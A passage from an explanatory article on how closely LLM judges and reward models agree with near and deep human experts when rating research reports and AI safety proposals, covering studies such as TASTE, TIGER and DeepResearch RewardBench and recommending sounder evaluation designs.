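In a follow-up, the experts reconsidered 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near and deep experts kept their own verdicts about equally often, in only 15–17% of cases. But the near experts switched significantly more often (p = 0.004), while the deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. The near experts may have learned something from the judge's reasons, or they may have lacked the knowledge to answer reasons that were merely plausible.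 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that the judge was plainly wrong about relevance, since even the deep experts seldom kept their own verdicts.

### One preference, many reasons

The answer recall rows show why a single overall preference is a poor guide to any particular quality. Near experts' overall preferences had no correlation with the judge's scores for covering the necessary points, but when the same experts rated coverage directly, their ratings did correlate with those scores (τ = 0.49). The judge's scores evidently reflected coverage to some extent, but coverage did not determine the experts' overall preferences.

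The deciding criteria varied from expert to expert. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Averaging their preferences produces a "human preference" that none of them may hold, and it could easily hide the views of a specialist who cares most about how a report weighs its evidence.

Citations are easier to check because a reader can look at the source. In a separate test, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and in 85% of the disagreements the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. A judge this lenient will overrate reports whose sources only roughly support them. This is more likely to happen with specialist claims than with general ones, because the conditions on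 a specialist claim are easier to get slightly wrong.

The benchmark builds its lists of necessary points by pooling candidate points and merging them automatically. The five experts preferred these lists to the alternatives in 70% of comparisons, against 28% for lists written by people. A pooled list can show a reader what one report omits if another report mentioned it.

### Choosing between research proposals

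Judging a research proposal goes beyond weighing evidence, because the results don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

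The researchers' first opinions hardly agreed. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched that of another who was not in the same discussion 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among researchers who said they were strongly confident after discussion, it was 68%. Anthropic, where two of the team work, explains that the team therefore looked for cases on which people do agree.

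The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. The team estimates that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the best of 19 guessing models would reach 60% fairly often. The one sign of real ability is that Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest. The lowest scores are also within the range of chance, so they don't necessarily mean that those models prefer what researchers reject.

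Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to two biases. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt. Examples of researchers' choices helped some models, but the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

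The transcripts of the researchers' discussions show why they disagreed. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and tractability differently. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal. In 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work, so even people with experience in the field sometimes had the same difficulty as outsiders.

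A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a proper chance to judge the proposals. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable, since the labels record quick opinions and no one ran the experiments to see which proposals were any good. The model's poor agreement with the researchers is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than it first seems.

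Models can learn something from people's taste. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models on ratings of research ideas by two people with PhDs and three language models. Reward models trained on one PhD's ratings predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time, almost as often as those trained on that person's own ratings (77% and 80%). Reward models trained on the language models' ratings predicted the PhDs' choices 46–67% of the time. Two of the language models, Gemini 3.7 and Haiku, were much more alike, at about 91%. Two people are too few to represent a profession, but the results suggest that agreement between several LLM judges should not be treated as a sign that they are right.

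### Reward models and long reports

Reward models trained on everyday chat, some of which favour vague answers, also judge research reports poorly. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups 866 reports into 331 comparisons, each containing two to four reports on the same task. The reports in each comparison differ in length by no more than 10%, excluding web addresses, so a judge can't succeed by choosing the longest.

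Nineteen models tried to pick the better report. The table gives a selection, with percentages correct:

| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Full order of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5 | 79.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
| Best reward model on average (70 billion parameters) | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
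| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

Most of the general language models did much better than the purpose-built reward models, which produce a score without writing out their reasoning. The best judge also depends on the task, since GPT-4.1 led when comparing two reports but fell well behind Gemini when comparing three.

The best of these scores are far above the 51.6% agreement the Allen Institute's judge reached across all comparisons, probably partly because the correct answers here came from other LLM judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini had scored the reports with detailed rubrics, and readers with PhDs or working towards them removed only the cases where their own view differed completely. The test therefore measures how well a judge without a rubric can reproduce the verdicts of judges with one. This is useful to developers who need a cheap reward, but it does not show whether a deep expert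 would agree with either kind of judge.

### A judge that agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, report a much more favourable result. They had an automated system develop research ideas, run small experiments and write reports, then used GPT-5.5 to judge which of two reports was better. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people online, all with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair, without knowing which method had produced the ideas.

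GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. Suppose each expert independently gives the consensus view 70% of the time and the opposite view 30% of the time. Two experts will then agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. A judge that always gave the consensus view would agree with any one expert 70% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5's result is therefore consistent with a judge that steadily follows the average opinion while individual experts vary. Such a judge is useful if average opinion is the target.

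Those readers were near experts at best, because the study screened them by degree and general field, not by whether they had worked on the report's subject. So the result doesn't conflict with Hwang and colleagues' finding that LLM judges resemble near experts, and may support it. Ten pairs is also a very small sample. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, though the paper discloses this and describes its human study as small.

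| Study | What people compared | Pairs | Two people agree | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, random questions | Reports on computer science | 600 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The same, near experts | Reports on familiar questions | 60 | Not measured | 65.0% |
| The same, deep experts | Reports on their own questions | 75 | Not measured | 57.3% |
| *TASTE* | Research proposals | 92 | 77% (estimate) | 60% |
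| *The Alien Space of Science* | Automated research reports | 10 | 58% | 68% |

*TASTE* is the only one of these studies with a large gap in the humans' favour, and filtering seems to be a big part of the reason. Before filtering, its researchers agreed 53% of the time, much like the readers in the other studies, and a model at 60% would have looked as good as a person. When people's verdicts are that noisy, a model can match their level of agreement without sharing whatever expertise they have, so cleaner human labels are needed to reveal what it lacks. The tasks also differ, since judging a proposal means estimating what might happen, while a report's citations and coverage are visible on the page.

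### What a sound procedure needs

A study testing whether a judge can recognise depth would start with deep experts on each question. They would write down what a good answer must contain before reading any reports, because a fluent report can make its choice of points seem natural. Near experts would then read the same reports. The Allen Institute study changed the questions and one system along with the readers, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from expertise.

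Everyone would rate the five properties of depth separately and also give an overall preference. Asking only whether a report covers "all aspects" would reward breadth. For the weighed evidence property, a specialist might record which study the report gives the most weight and whether the stated reason is sound. An LLM judge's answers could then be compared with the specialist's on those specific points.

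Reports should be similar in length, and a common format helps too, though Elicit's results suggest checking that reformatting hasn't damaged any of the reports. A judge should also see each pair in both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives credit only if a model chooses correctly both times, so a model that always picks the first option scores zero instead of 50%.

The results should include how often the experts disagreed and over what, with ties shown separately from opposite preferences, and how similar the systems were. In the Allen Institute data, when one system was strong and the other weak, two experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs and the judge agreed with them on 83.7%. For the two best systems, those figures fell to 55.3% and 43.4%. A judge may therefore look excellent on a benchmark that includes a few poor systems but be no help in choosing between two good reports.

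Confirming a difference as small as the one between near and deep experts would take roughly 600 pairs of reports per group if each group judged reports on different questions. At the study's pace of 90 minutes for three pairs, that is about 300 hours of reading per group. If both groups read the same reports, fewer pairs should be needed, because differences between the questions would no longer affect the comparison.
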